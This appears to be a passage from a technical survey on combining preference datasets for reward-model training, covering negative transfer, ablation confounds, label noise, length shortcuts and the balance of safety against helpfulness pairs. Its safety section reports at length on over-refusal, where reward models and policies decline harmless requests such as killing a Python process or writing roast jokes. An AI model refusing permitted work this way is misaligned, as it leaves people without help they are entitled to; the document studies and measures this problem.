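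None of these ablations removes a source, so they can't show which of the 40 or more sources a developer could drop. In reinforcement learning, the new 8B Llama reward model produced better policies than the older Skywork 8B model. It raised a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B policy's average on four chat tests from 33.2 to 40.9, while the older model lowered it to 31.6. A Qwen 2.5 7B policy that started at 40.0 reached 52.3 with the new reward model and 45.9 with the old one.

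## Detecting and explaining negative transfer

Negative transfer occurs when adding a source or raising its weight lowers a reward model's performance on some domain. For an added source, the difference $S(M \cup \{s\}) - S(M)$ from the previous section is then negative when $S$ measures that domain alone. The effect depends on the domain and on the baseline mixture $M$, so a source can help code while hurting math, or help one mixture and hurt another.

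In *RM-OPD*, the choice of baseline changes the conclusion. Its researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter reward model on math pairs alone, then on math and code, then on math, code and safety. These are its accuracies on RewardBench:

| Training data | Safety | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 71.9 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| Math | 68.9 | 96.4 | 91.6 |
| Math and code | 68.0 | 94.0 | 93.4 |
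| Math, code and safety | 82.2 | 92.6 | 93.8 |

The full mixture scored 6.0 points higher on math than the base model but 3.8 points lower than the math-only model. Adding code accounts for 2.5 points of that drop and adding safety for 1.3. These effects also depend on the choice of test. On an average of four math tests, adding code did little harm, while adding safety lowered the score by 3.0 points.

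### Three tests and what each one confounds

The first test is to add one source to the current mixture and retrain. This changes not only the content of the data but also its total size, the number of updates and the share of every other source. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) added its dataset, PsyCoPref, to HelpSteer2. PsyCoPref has 34,329 training pairs, in which language models respond to people describing personal problems and GPT-4o scores the responses against seven counselling principles. Adding it raised an 8-billion-parameter reward model's RewardBench accuracy from 86.6% to 87.2%, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 83.6% to 86.1%. But it made the training set more than four times as large, so the gain could have come from the extra training.

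The second test starts from the full pool and leaves one source out. It suits a developer deciding what to drop, but it has the same confounds in reverse, even when the number of updates is fixed. In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for 400 steps of 128 prompts on four sources with roughly 138,000 pairs in total. If they sampled in proportion to size, the model saw each pair about 0.4 times. Without the 80,000 Skywork pairs, the same 400 steps would cover each remaining pair about 0.9 times. Any change in the code score would then reflect both the loss of Skywork and more than twice as much training on the code pairs.

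The third test replaces some of the old pairs with pairs from the new source and keeps the total and the number of updates fixed. This removes the effect of size, but the result now combines the effect of adding the new pairs with the effect of losing the old ones. Another run can separate these effects. If the total is 100,000 pairs and 10,000 come from the new source, training on only the remaining 90,000 old pairs shows how much the displaced 10,000 contributed.

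Zhang and colleagues ran a fixed-budget test with 10,000 pairs and the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training data | Counselling test | RewardBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 HelpSteer2 pairs | 85.5 | 88.8 | 87.1 |
| 5,000 pairs from each | 95.8 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| 10,000 PsyCoPref pairs | 96.3 | 74.5 | 85.4 |

Mixing the two sources helped here. Replacing half of HelpSteer2 with PsyCoPref's counselling pairs raised the counselling score by 10.3 points and didn't lower RewardBench accuracy. Replacing half of PsyCoPref with HelpSteer2 raised RewardBench accuracy by 15.1 points and lowered the counselling score by 0.5 points, or about 12 of the 2,324 counselling test pairs. The first 5,000 pairs from each source evidently taught the model most of what it needed for that source's test, so replacing the second 5,000 barely changed its score.

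The counselling test probably makes mixing look easier than it usually is. GPT-4o labelled both the training pairs and the test pairs, and each test pair contrasts the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one. A harder test might have shown a larger loss from halving PsyCoPref. Still, dataset size can't explain the mixture's advantage, because the budget was fixed.

### Sources that interact

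Testing sources one at a time can mislead when their effects depend on each other. For two sources $s$ and $t$, the interaction is

$$I(s,t) = S(M \cup \{s,t\}) - S(M \cup \{s\}) - S(M \cup \{t\}) + S(M)$$

Suppose two similar sources each raise the score by 2 points alone and by 2.5 points together. Their interaction is −1.5. Leaving out either source lowers the score by only half a point, so a developer who relies on that test might drop both and lose 2.5 points. Sources with contradictory labels can also have a negative interaction, since each may work well until the other is added.

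Complementary sources interact positively. *Cheems* (2025), which presents a Chinese preference dataset, found that neither the human-labelled part nor the GPT-labelled part was sufficient alone. The GPT-labelled part did worse on the project's own benchmark, and the human-labelled part did poorly on RewardBench, probably because that part was small.

Measuring the interaction between two sources takes four training runs, and six sources form 15 pairs, so testing every pair is rarely practical. Good pairs to test first are sources that share prompts but come from different labellers, and sources that look redundant with each other.

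### How large a drop has to be

A measured drop can come from chance, because the test has a limited number of items and because retraining with another random seed gives a slightly different model.

To account for the items, a developer can compare both models on the same test and look only at the items where one is right and the other wrong. If the baseline alone is right on $b$ items and the new model alone is right on $c$, McNemar's test computes

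$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

A $z$ above about 2 is unlikely to come from the choice of items. The math accuracies in *RM-OPD* match a test of 447 problems, on which the math-only model made 16 errors, the math-and-code model 27, and the three-domain model 33. The math-only and three-domain models can differ on at most 49 problems, so $z$ is at least $17/\sqrt{49}$, or 2.4. The 3.8-point fall between them is therefore larger than item noise would usually produce. The 1.3-point fall after adding safety data amounts to six problems, and if the models before and after differed on 30 problems, $z$ would be 1.1.

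If two models disagree on a share $q$ of the items, detecting a drop of $\delta$ four times out of five takes roughly $7.85\,q/\delta^2$ items at the usual 5% significance level. With 10% disagreement, that is about 310 items for a 5-point drop, 2,000 for a 2-point drop and 7,900 for a 1-point drop. At that rate, the 183 prompts in the math section of RewardBench 2 are enough to reliably detect only drops of about 6.5 points or more.

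More test items don't reduce the variation between seeds. If single runs of the same mixture have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a 1-point drop takes five or six runs of each mixture, and a 2-point drop takes about three. Averaging over seeds doesn't remove item noise, because every run is scored on the same items. Driss and colleagues remove some of the variation between seeds by matching random seeds when they compare weighted and unweighted models. Matching helps less when a developer adds a source, because the new pairs change the order of the data even if the seed is the same.

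Testing six sources on five category scores gives 30 chances to find a drop. At the 5% level, one or two would look significant even if no source had any effect.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF after reversing between 0% and 50% of the labels, using five seeds for an 86-million-parameter model and three for a 2-billion-parameter one. Reversing 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, but a statistical test across seeds still detected the difference. McNemar's test on single models detected corruption from 20% upward. Wu notes that these methods need several models or a clean reference, which developers seldom have in deployment. In an ablation, the baseline mixture can serve as the reference.

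### Contradictory labels: an example with length

Suppose the longer response wins 70% of the time in source A and 30% of the time in source B, and that the reward model sees only which response is longer. It then has one parameter, $w$, the score gap in favour of the longer response. If A has share $a$ of the training, the best fit is again the weighted average of the two sources' rates:

$$\sigma(w) = 0.7a + 0.3(1-a) = 0.3 + 0.4a$$

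When A makes up 80% of the mixture, $\sigma(w)$ is 0.62 and $w$ is 0.49. The model always ranks the longer response first, so it is right on 70% of A and 30% of B.

| A's share | $\sigma(w)$ | Accuracy on A | Accuracy on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.70 | 70% | 30% |
| 80% | 0.62 | 70% | 30% |
| 51% | 0.504 | 70% | 30% |
| 49% | 0.496 | 30% | 70% |
| 0% | 0.30 | 30% | 70% |

A model trained only on B would get 70% on B, so the negative transfer from A is 40 points. Reducing A's share from 80% to 51% doesn't change either accuracy. When A's share falls just below half, the preference flips and the negative transfer harms only A. No weight gives good accuracy on both sources.

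The loss shows the approaching flip before accuracy does. B's average loss falls from 0.82 when A has 80% of the weight to 0.70 when A has 51%, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Tracking each source's loss is therefore more informative than tracking accuracy alone.

Now add a feature $d$ that equals 1 in A's domain and −1 in B's, and let the score gap in favour of the longer response be $v \cdot d$. The best value of $v$ is 0.85. The model then prefers longer responses in A's domain and shorter ones in B's, and gets 70% on both. With enough data, the mixture weights no longer affect the result. The feature has to change how the model treats length, because a term for the domain alone would add the same amount to both responses and cancel out of the score gap.

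Reweighting settles a conflict in favour of one source. This is useful when the developer trusts one set of labels more, or when the policy will mostly receive prompts like those in one source. If both sources are right in their own domains, the model needs a way to tell the domains apart. If the prompt doesn't show which domain applies, the developer can add an instruction that states it. If one source is wrong, correcting or removing its labels is better than lowering its weight.

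The model can also learn the wrong distinction. Suppose A's labellers wanted detailed answers and B's wanted brief ones, but A contains only code prompts and B only chat. The model could fit both sources by learning that code answers should be long, and then misjudge code answers for someone who wants brevity. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) studies this problem with six training sets that vary how strongly prompt type correlates with the user's objective. The goal is a reward model that still works when that correlation no longer holds. For a mixture, this means collecting some pairs with rare combinations, such as code prompts from people who want short answers.

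### Conflicting gradients

*RM-OPD* explains the same kind of conflict through gradients. Let $g_d$ be the gradient of domain $d$'s loss, $\lambda_d$ its weight and $\eta$ the learning rate. One training step then lowers the loss on domain $e$ by approximately

$$\eta \sum_{d} \lambda_d \,(g_d \cdot g_e)$$

The term with $d = e$ is the contribution of domain $e$'s own data and is never negative. Another domain's term is negative when its gradient opposes $e$'s, and if the sum of all terms is negative, the loss on $e$ rises. In the length example at $w=0$, the gradients are −0.2 for A and 0.2 for B. With 80% of the data from A, B's data contribute 0.008 to B's sum and A's contribute −0.032, so a step raises B's loss by $0.024\eta$.

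Most evidence on gradient conflict in large models comes from training policy models rather than reward models. *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found frequent conflicts between chat and math gradients, with large differences between parts of the network. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) found that the cosine similarity between the full-model gradients for math and question answering stayed close to zero throughout training, although math performance later fell.

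Both findings can be true if conflicts in a few parts of the network don't show up when the cosine is measured over all the parameters. A cosine near zero is therefore weak evidence that two domains are safe to mix, though a strongly negative one is a good reason to run the ablation.

### Shared shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the labels without being the reason for them. Length is the most familiar example. If labellers in several sources favour longer answers, even for different reasons, all of those sources teach the reward model to prefer length, and reweighting among them won't help. This preference harms the model in domains where the better answer is often the shorter one.

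Noisy labels can make a reward model rely more on a shortcut such as response length. In Wu's experiments, the correlation between a response's length and its score rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.39 when half the labels were reversed, which left them with no information about quality. Adding a noisy source to a mixture could therefore make the reward model more biased toward length even if the source's labellers did not prefer longer responses.

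Similarly, when a source contains only harmful prompts, the preferred response is usually a refusal, so a model can fit the labels without learning when to answer. That model then does worse on harmless prompts from other sources. In the Tulu 2.5 experiments, Chatbot Arena's votes had the opposite effect and made policies less safe.

A developer can test for a shortcut with a fixed set of pairs in which the shortcut favors the wrong response, such as a short correct answer paired with a long incorrect one. If accuracy on these pairs falls after the developer adds a source, but accuracy on ordinary pairs holds steady, the source has probably strengthened the shortcut. The developer can then correct the bias in the source or add pairs that break the pattern. *Cheems*, for instance, improved its reward models by adjusting the data for length bias.

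### Label noise

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports noise in public preference datasets regardless of who labelled them, and argues that the noise depends on the prompt because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests. In Wu's study, 50 people labelled pairs from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. Wu also notes that correcting a scoring bug in UltraFeedback changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

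Wu also measured how quickly random noise shrinks the score gaps. Reversing 16% of labels halved the smaller model's average gap, and reversing 33% halved the larger model's. The smaller model's accuracy stayed above 61% with up to 30% of labels reversed. The damage was more visible when Wu used the reward models to choose among up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random picks, according to a model trained on the clean labels. The corrupted model's own scores did not reveal this problem, because they kept rising as it chose from more responses.

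Other sources in a mixture can dilute one source's label noise. Suppose a source with 30% of its labels reversed supplies a fifth of the pairs. If the other sources are clean and express the same preferences, only 6% of all labels are wrong. But if the noisy source is the only one covering a domain, 30% of the model's training labels in that domain are wrong. Random noise is therefore most likely to do visible harm in domains that few other sources cover.

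The harm from label errors also depends on which pairs they affect. Wu compared reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the largest score gaps and on the 30% with the smallest. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while errors on the clear pairs left it largely intact. This is surprising, because a reversed label on a clear pair produces a larger gradient. The result comes from a single dataset, but if it holds elsewhere, a source's average error rate is a poor guide to how much harm it will do.

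Label noise affects some categories more than others. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained a Llama 3.1 8B reward model on HelpSteer2 after replacing various shares of the labels with random ones. RewardBench's Safety score stayed between 74.3 and 89.5 unless all the labels were random. The paper suggests that safety preferences have a clearer signal. Alternatively, the base model may already separate refusals from harmful answers, so a few correct labels are enough to show which should score higher. Either way, a developer who watches only the Safety score could miss a noisy source.

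*When Data is the Algorithm* uses a quick check that scores both responses in every pair with an independent reward model. In UltraFeedback and HelpSteer, a noticeable share of the rejected responses received the higher score. Some of these disagreements are the scoring model's errors, so they are more useful for choosing pairs to inspect than for measuring noise.

Removing bad pairs can help even though it shrinks the dataset. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trained one reward model on all of its HH-RLHF data and another only on pairs that it classified as robust. The second model produced better policies. This result is more convincing because that model had less data, which would normally be a disadvantage.

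### Small sources and crowding out

A source can do harm without contradicting the others if it contributes most of the gradient. *RM-OPD* found this in its second stage, where the reward model learns from domain specialists at every token of its written judgments. Math judgments are long, so math supplied 63.3% of the tokens, compared with 22.0% for code and 14.8% for safety. Averaging over tokens therefore gives math the most influence.

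The researchers corrected this by multiplying each domain's loss by its target share divided by its actual share. If the targets are equal thirds, the factors are about 0.53 for math, 1.52 for code and 2.26 for safety. The correction raised average accuracy by 3.4 points on code and 2.5 on safety, and lowered it by 0.1 on math.

This pattern helps distinguish crowding out from conflict. When a source is crowded out, raising its weight improves its domain with little harm to the others. When labels conflict, as in the length example, improving one domain makes the other worse. A standard reward model gives each pair one loss regardless of length, so it doesn't have this token imbalance. However, differences in source size and gradient size can crowd out a domain in the same way.

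### Do larger models fit more noise?

Ivison and colleagues suggested that their 70B reward model lost accuracy on Reasoning because it had more capacity to fit noisy StackExchange pairs. The test in which Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the labels provides some evidence on model size. Each model kept this much of its best held-out accuracy:

| Training data | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
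|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

The plain 7B model lost much more than the smaller models on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, which supports the hypothesis. The chat version has the same number of parameters but lost far less, so capacity can't be the whole explanation. Its developers had already trained it partly on HH-RLHF, which may account for its result on that dataset. Wu found the opposite relationship with size, but the two models in that study also differed in architecture.

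A more direct test would be to reverse the labels on a known set of training pairs and check how often models of each size learn the reversed labels. If the larger model learns them more often, cleaning the source or stopping training earlier is likely to help.

### Measuring a source before mixing it

Shen and colleagues propose measures of scale, noise and information content that a developer can calculate for each source before running ablations.

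Scale here refers to how accuracy grows with the amount of data. Accuracy rose most with each doubling of SafeRLHF, by 2.4% to 4.7% depending on the model. Models needed at least half of SafeRLHF to reach 95% of their final accuracy, but only 10% to 25% of HH-RLHF. With a fixed data budget, a mixture can probably drop many pairs from a source like HH-RLHF without losing much accuracy, while cutting SafeRLHF would lower accuracy more.

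Shen and colleagues use the label-reversal test above as a stress test for noise. If a share $e$ of the labels is already wrong and the developer reverses a further share $f$ at random, the remaining signal is proportional to $(1-2e)(1-2f)$. When 30% of the labels are reversed, this product is 0.36 if 5% were already wrong and 0.20 if 25% were. Shen and colleagues also examine the model's predicted probabilities, which approached one half faster under added noise for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other two datasets. They take this as a sign that HH-RLHF may have been noisier from the start.

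Calibration error, the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, is less useful for detecting negative transfer. For a model trained on UltraFeedback, reversing 30% of the labels lowered it from 0.183 to 0.086. The noise had reduced the model's overconfidence, so a lower calibration error doesn't mean the labels are better.

They measure information content by converting both responses in a pair into vectors with a small embedding model and calculating the cosine similarity. They call a pair high-information if the similarity is below 0.8. Training on these pairs often improved the 350-million-parameter model compared with training on a random sample of the same size, but made little difference to models of 1 billion parameters or more. Discarding similar pairs is therefore hard to justify for a modern reward model, especially in math, where a correct solution and an incorrect one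 may differ by a single step.

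## Weighting safety comparisons against helpfulness comparisons

Safety comparisons can cause problems when they have too much weight or too little. In most other domains, the main risk is too little weight. Too many math pairs may hurt chat or code, but they rarely make the reward model worse at math. With too few safety pairs, a reward model gives a high score to any clear and complete answer, even when the request was for a scam email. With too many of the wrong kind, it scores refusals higher whenever a prompt sounds dangerous. A policy trained with that reward model then refuses harmless requests, which *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) calls over-refusal. The paper gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program.

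### What each type of pair teaches

The number of safety pairs matters less than what they contrast. These examples are invented, apart from the Python question:

| Type of pair | Prompt | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt | Write an email that tricks people into sending me money | Declines | Writes the email |
| Harmless prompt that looks harmful | How to kill a python process | Gives the command | Declines to discuss killing |
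| Harmless prompt, both responses safe | How do I store bleach at home? | Explains where to keep it and what to keep it away from | Only advises reading the label |
| Harmful prompt, both responses safe | The scam email again | Declines, explains the harm and suggests legitimate help with money | Declines in one line |
| Harmful prompt, both responses unsafe | The scam email again | Writes a clumsy email | Writes a convincing one |

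A reward model trained only on the top row learns the shortcut that refusals are always better than answers. The second row contains counterexamples, and the ratio between the two rows determines how strongly the model favours refusing.

Suppose a mixture of 100,000 pairs has 9,000 from the top row, 1,000 from the second row and 90,000 about unrelated topics. If the model doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound similar, the best-fitting gap is $\log 9$, or 2.2, in favour of refusing, because refusals win 90% of the safety pairs. Halving the weight of all 10,000 safety pairs or adding pairs about poetry or algebra leaves the gap at 2.2, because neither changes the ratio of harmful to harmless prompts. Giving the 1,000 harmless pairs four times as much weight cuts it to $\log(9/4)$, or 0.81.

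Harmless pairs help most when their prompts resemble the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) tested this with supervised fine-tuning. It extracted the phrases in harmful training prompts that set off refusals, then built harmless examples around them. Models trained with general harmless instructions from the Alpaca dataset still over-refused heavily. Models trained with the matched examples over-refused much less, and their safety still improved. This evidence is indirect because reward models learn from comparisons rather than example responses, but preference pairs can have the same imbalance between harmful and harmless prompts.

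Training on HH-RLHF seems to have caused exaggerated caution in some models. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) trained three base models on the full dataset, and they refused 61%, 44% and 62% of unsafe prompts. The paper attributes the models' exaggerated caution to keywords that appear too often in the harmlessness data. The researchers built a filtered version of the dataset to test whether models were associating harm with words for identity groups. Two of the three models refused less often when trained on this version.

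### Anthropic's mixing experiments

HH-RLHF comes from an Anthropic project that varied the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness comparisons, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked for assistance and chose the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and marked the more harmful response. The researchers then trained reward models on mixtures from all helpfulness to all harmlessness, in steps of 10 percentage points, always with 42,000 pairs in total.

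Models trained only on safety comparisons or only on helpfulness comparisons scored far below chance on the other kind. A model that had learned nothing about the other kind would score about 50%, so these models must have learned preferences that favor the worse response there. The Skywork team later found the same pattern when it trained a model only on the harmlessness and red-team parts of HH-RLHF.

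Models trained on a mixture of safety and helpfulness comparisons did well on both tests, and larger models were less sensitive to the exact ratio. Average accuracy had a distinct peak near the middle of the range of ratios for small models, while for large models it rose steeply when some of the missing kind of data was added, then stayed nearly flat. So for a large model, including both kinds of data matters much more than finding the best ratio.

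Bai and colleagues also kept all the data and changed the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{helpfulness}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{harmlessness}}$$

Raising $\lambda$ from 1 to 10 lowered helpfulness accuracy by 7.4% for a 13-million-parameter model and by 1.5% for a 52-billion-parameter one. The public release has 122,387 helpfulness pairs and 43,966 harmlessness pairs, so if $\lambda = 1$ counts every pair equally, a tenfold increase would raise the harmlessness pairs' share of the total weight from about 26% to 78%.

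They suggest that the models first classify the prompt and then apply the preference that suits it, and that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The model in the length example handled its conflicting labels the same way. Parameter counts from 2022 don't translate directly to current models, so a developer should test a new base model's sensitivity rather than infer it from size. The conflict also seems specific to helpfulness and harmlessness, because large models trained on summarization comparisons together with the helpful and harmless data did equally well on both.

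A reward model that does well on both tests can still produce an over-cautious policy. Earlier in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive prompt, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed mild displeasure. They concluded that training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The policy's scores on red-team prompts had reached the upper tail of the scores in the comparison data, while its scores on helpfulness prompts remained well within the normal range.

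The researchers give two reasons. First, a reply such as "I can't answer that" is enough to score very well on a harmful prompt, and learning when to use it is easier than learning to be helpful. Second, the crowdworkers had marked the worse response at each step, so the data contained examples of what to avoid but few excellent replies to harmful requests. The table of pair types has no row that contrasts a thoughtful refusal with a curt one. The researchers partly fixed the problem without changing the reward model, by using a larger fraction of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They also proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response in future.

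### Meta's two recipes for Llama 2

When Meta built Llama 2-Chat in 2023, it trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used both kinds of data for each. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness pairs and an equal amount of other data, sampled from its safety pairs and from open datasets. The safety model trained on all of Meta's safety pairs and Anthropic's harmlessness pairs. Helpfulness data from Meta and open sources made up the remaining 10% of its mixture.

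Meta then tested both models on both kinds of data:

| Reward model | Meta helpfulness | Meta safety | Anthropic helpfulness | Anthropic harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 71.0 |
| Safety | 56.2 | 64.5 | 55.4 | 74.7 |

The safety model fell further behind outside its specialty than the helpfulness model did. It trailed by 7.0 and 16.6 points on the helpfulness tests, while the helpfulness model trailed by only 1.7 and 3.7 points on the two safety tests. The training mixtures are a likely reason, since other data made up a large share of the helpfulness model's mixture but only 10% of the safety model's. Meta chose the proportions after extensive experiments but published no accuracies for the ratios it rejected, so the size of the mixture's effect is unknown.

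Meta said it included 10% helpfulness data because this especially improved accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe. Those pairs made up 47% of its safety data. Both responses were unsafe in another 35%, and in the remaining 18% the annotator preferred a safe response to an unsafe one. Meta excluded pairs in which the annotator preferred the unsafe response. When both responses are safe, the choice presumably depends more on general quality, which the model can learn from helpfulness pairs.

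The average accuracy on Meta's safety test is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes safe responses from unsafe ones. An early version of the safety model averaged 63.7%, but it correctly ranked 93.0% of pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, compared with 56.0% of pairs with two safe responses and 59.5% of pairs with two unsafe ones. The gap between Meta's final safety and helpfulness models is also clearer on safety pairs in which annotators rated one response "significantly better". The safety model misranked 5.7% of these pairs and the helpfulness model 10.1%.

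Meta added a loss term that taught its safety reward model to classify responses as safe or unsafe. Average accuracy rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%, but recall, the share of unsafe responses caught at a fixed score cutoff, rose from 73.0% to 90.4%. The extra term helps because Bradley–Terry scores alone aren't comparable across prompts. Meta needed a cutoff because its combined reward switched to the safety score whenever that score was low. A developer who plans to use a cutoff should measure recall separately from pair accuracy.

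### When to drop pairs that don't differ in safety

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, needed a reward model to judge whether attacks on a chatbot had succeeded. They started with more than 300,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. In preliminary experiments, pairs with two safe or two unsafe responses lowered accuracy on their own test set, though they don't report by how much. They inspected those pairs, found that the two responses often differed little in safety, and concluded that the labels were adding noise.

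They kept only the 51,166 safe–unsafe pairs, about a sixth of the source. To these they added 42,393 harmlessness pairs from Anthropic and 20,034 pairs of responses whose GPT-3.5 safety ratings differed by at least three points on a five-point scale. The final set had 113,593 pairs. The reward model scored 72.5% on Anthropic's harmlessness test, between the scores of Meta's helpfulness and safety models.

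The two teams had different goals, which explains the apparent conflict with Meta's decision to add helpfulness data for pairs with two safe responses. A model that detects successful attacks only has to separate safe responses from unsafe ones, regardless of quality. A reward model used to train a chatbot also has to rank pairs of safe responses, because once the chatbot stops producing dangerous answers, nearly all its responses will be safe. Safety data made up only of safe–unsafe pairs doesn't train the reward model to prefer a useful refusal to an empty one.

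For a general reward model, relabelling pairs is often better than deleting them. If two responses are equally safe, asking annotators which is more helpful replaces a nearly random safety label with a meaningful one. Pairs with two unsafe responses are harder to justify. They can guide an early policy towards less harmful answers, but they also train the model to prefer one harmful answer to another, and they matter little once the policy usually refuses.

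### How over-refusal grows with safety data

Meta also trained the policy with different amounts of safety data, from none to all of its roughly 100,000 samples, while holding helpfulness data at about 900,000 samples. As safety data increased, the policy handled risky prompts much better, and its average helpfulness score stayed constant.

False refusals rose, though the average did not show it. With all the safety data, the policy wrongly refused only about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts. The rate was much higher on 210 harmless prompts that Meta chose because they looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe, and it grew as Meta added safety data.

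One of Meta's examples shows how a reward model can encourage refusals. A user asked for jokes for a comedy roast. The policy trained with 1% of the safety data told some jokes, and the safety model scored its reply 0.05. The policy trained with all the safety data declined, and scored 0.93. The helpfulness model scored the jokes higher, at 0.65 against 0.38 for the refusal. The policy already declined, at least at first, with 25% of the safety data, which was less than 3% of all its training samples. Meta picked this example to illustrate the trend, so it doesn't establish a general threshold, but it shows that a small share of the mixture can change behaviour on borderline prompts.

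Newer work confirms the tension but doesn't settle the best share for a reward model. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train two vision-language models on preference pairs for harmlessness, helpfulness or both. One of their tests pairs images and questions that are harmless separately but risky together. It measures how often the model responds safely and how often it responds effectively, which penalizes simplistic refusals.

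| Preference pairs | Qwen2.5-VL, safe | Qwen2.5-VL, effective | LLaVA-1.5, safe | LLaVA-1.5, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 92.2 | 14.4 | 90.4 |
| Harmlessness only | 59.6 | 89.8 | 32.3 | 70.1 |
| Helpfulness only | 34.3 | 95.2 | 30.5 | 88.6 |
| Both | 51.2 | 92.6 | 41.4 | 82.7 |

For Qwen, combining the pairs gave a compromise between safety and effectiveness. For LLaVA, it gave the safest model of the four and recovered most of the effectiveness lost by training on harmlessness pairs alone. The effect of combining the pairs can therefore depend on the base model.

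Wen and colleagues also trained reward models whose trade-off depends on the prompt. GPT-4o rated each response's helpfulness and harmlessness and chose their weights, putting all the weight on helpfulness for some queries and weighting the two equally for neutral ones. A reward model with a single output matched the weighted preference on 79.1% of pairs whose scores differed by at least 2. One trained to predict both ratings along with the weighted score reached 96.3%. The test labels came from the same GPT-4o process, so the separate ratings helped the model learn GPT-4o's trade-off, which may differ from the one people would choose.

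*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) corrects the balance during policy training instead. For harmless prompts, it averages a Skywork-Reward-V2 score with a judgment from GPT-5-mini, which rates how much a response refuses, from 1 (a direct answer) to 5 (a complete refusal). This directly discourages over-refusal without retraining the reward model, but the developer has to know in advance which prompts are harmless.

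### Choosing a safety share

A developer should track two error rates. The missed-harm rate, $m$, is the share of harmful prompts on which the reward model scores a harmful answer above a refusal. The false-refusal rate, $f$, is the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts on which it scores a refusal above a good answer. A single Safety score can stay the same when both rates change. If $m$ falls from 10% to 4% while $f$ rises from 8% to 14%, accuracy is unchanged on a test with equal numbers of each type of prompt.

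Published mixtures suggest starting with a fairly small share of safety pairs. WildGuardMix, the safety source in the first Skywork mixture, made up only about 2% of the pairs once Malik and colleagues had added the Tulu 3 data, yet most of Skywork's advantage on Safety remained. Other sources in the pool also contain some safety pairs, so the total safety share was higher. For a base model that has already had safety training, 5% to 10% is a reasonable first trial, but a plain base model may need more.

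The developer can then train reward models at several shares, such as 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%, keeping the total number of pairs and the mix of pair types fixed. If $m$ falls and $f$ stays flat, more safety data is still helping. If $f$ rises as $m$ falls, the next step is to add harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones, before reducing the safety share. If both rates then fall, the balance of pair types was the problem. If both stay high at every share, the labels may be noisy or the base model may be unable to tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

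When a trade-off remains, the choice depends on how common each kind of prompt is and how costly each error is. Let $p$ and $q$ be the fractions of the policy's prompts that are harmful and that only look harmful, and let $c_m$ and $c_f$ be the costs of the two errors. The best share then minimizes

$$p\,c_m\,m + q\,c_f\,f$$

Suppose a 5% safety share gives $m = 8\%$ and $f = 3\%$, while a 20% share gives $m = 4\%$ and $f = 9\%$. If harmful prompts and prompts that only look harmful are equally common, the larger share is better only when a missed harm is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false refusal. If prompts that only look harmful are ten times as common as harmful ones, a missed harm has to be more than 15 times as bad.

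*Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) instead combines the policy's two error rates into an F1 score, in which refusing a harmful request counts as a correct detection and refusing a harmless one as a false alarm. This score depends on the test's mix of harmful and harmless prompts. A policy that refuses 90% of 300 harmful prompts and 10% of 500 harmless ones gets an F1 of 0.87. With 5,000 harmless prompts, the same refusal rates would give 0.50. The paper also draws its harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction set, and Meta's results suggest that such prompts reveal far fewer false refusals than borderline prompts do.

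Refusals also vary in quality, which neither error rate measures. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) gives reward models the same query with five response strategies and standardizes the scores within each model. A developer can use this method to check whether a reward model prefers a partial answer or a helpful explanation to a flat refusal.

The last step is to check the policy itself, because a better Safety score for the reward model does not always make the policy safer, as happened with the Tulu 2.5 mixture. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) audits language models for both over-refusal and harmful compliance, and the same two measurements can be used after a short PPO or best-of-N run. If the reward model has low error rates on both kinds of pair but the policy still refuses too much, the next step is to change the prompts used in reinforcement learning, as Bai and colleagues did.

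## Math and code comparisons when answers can be checked automatically

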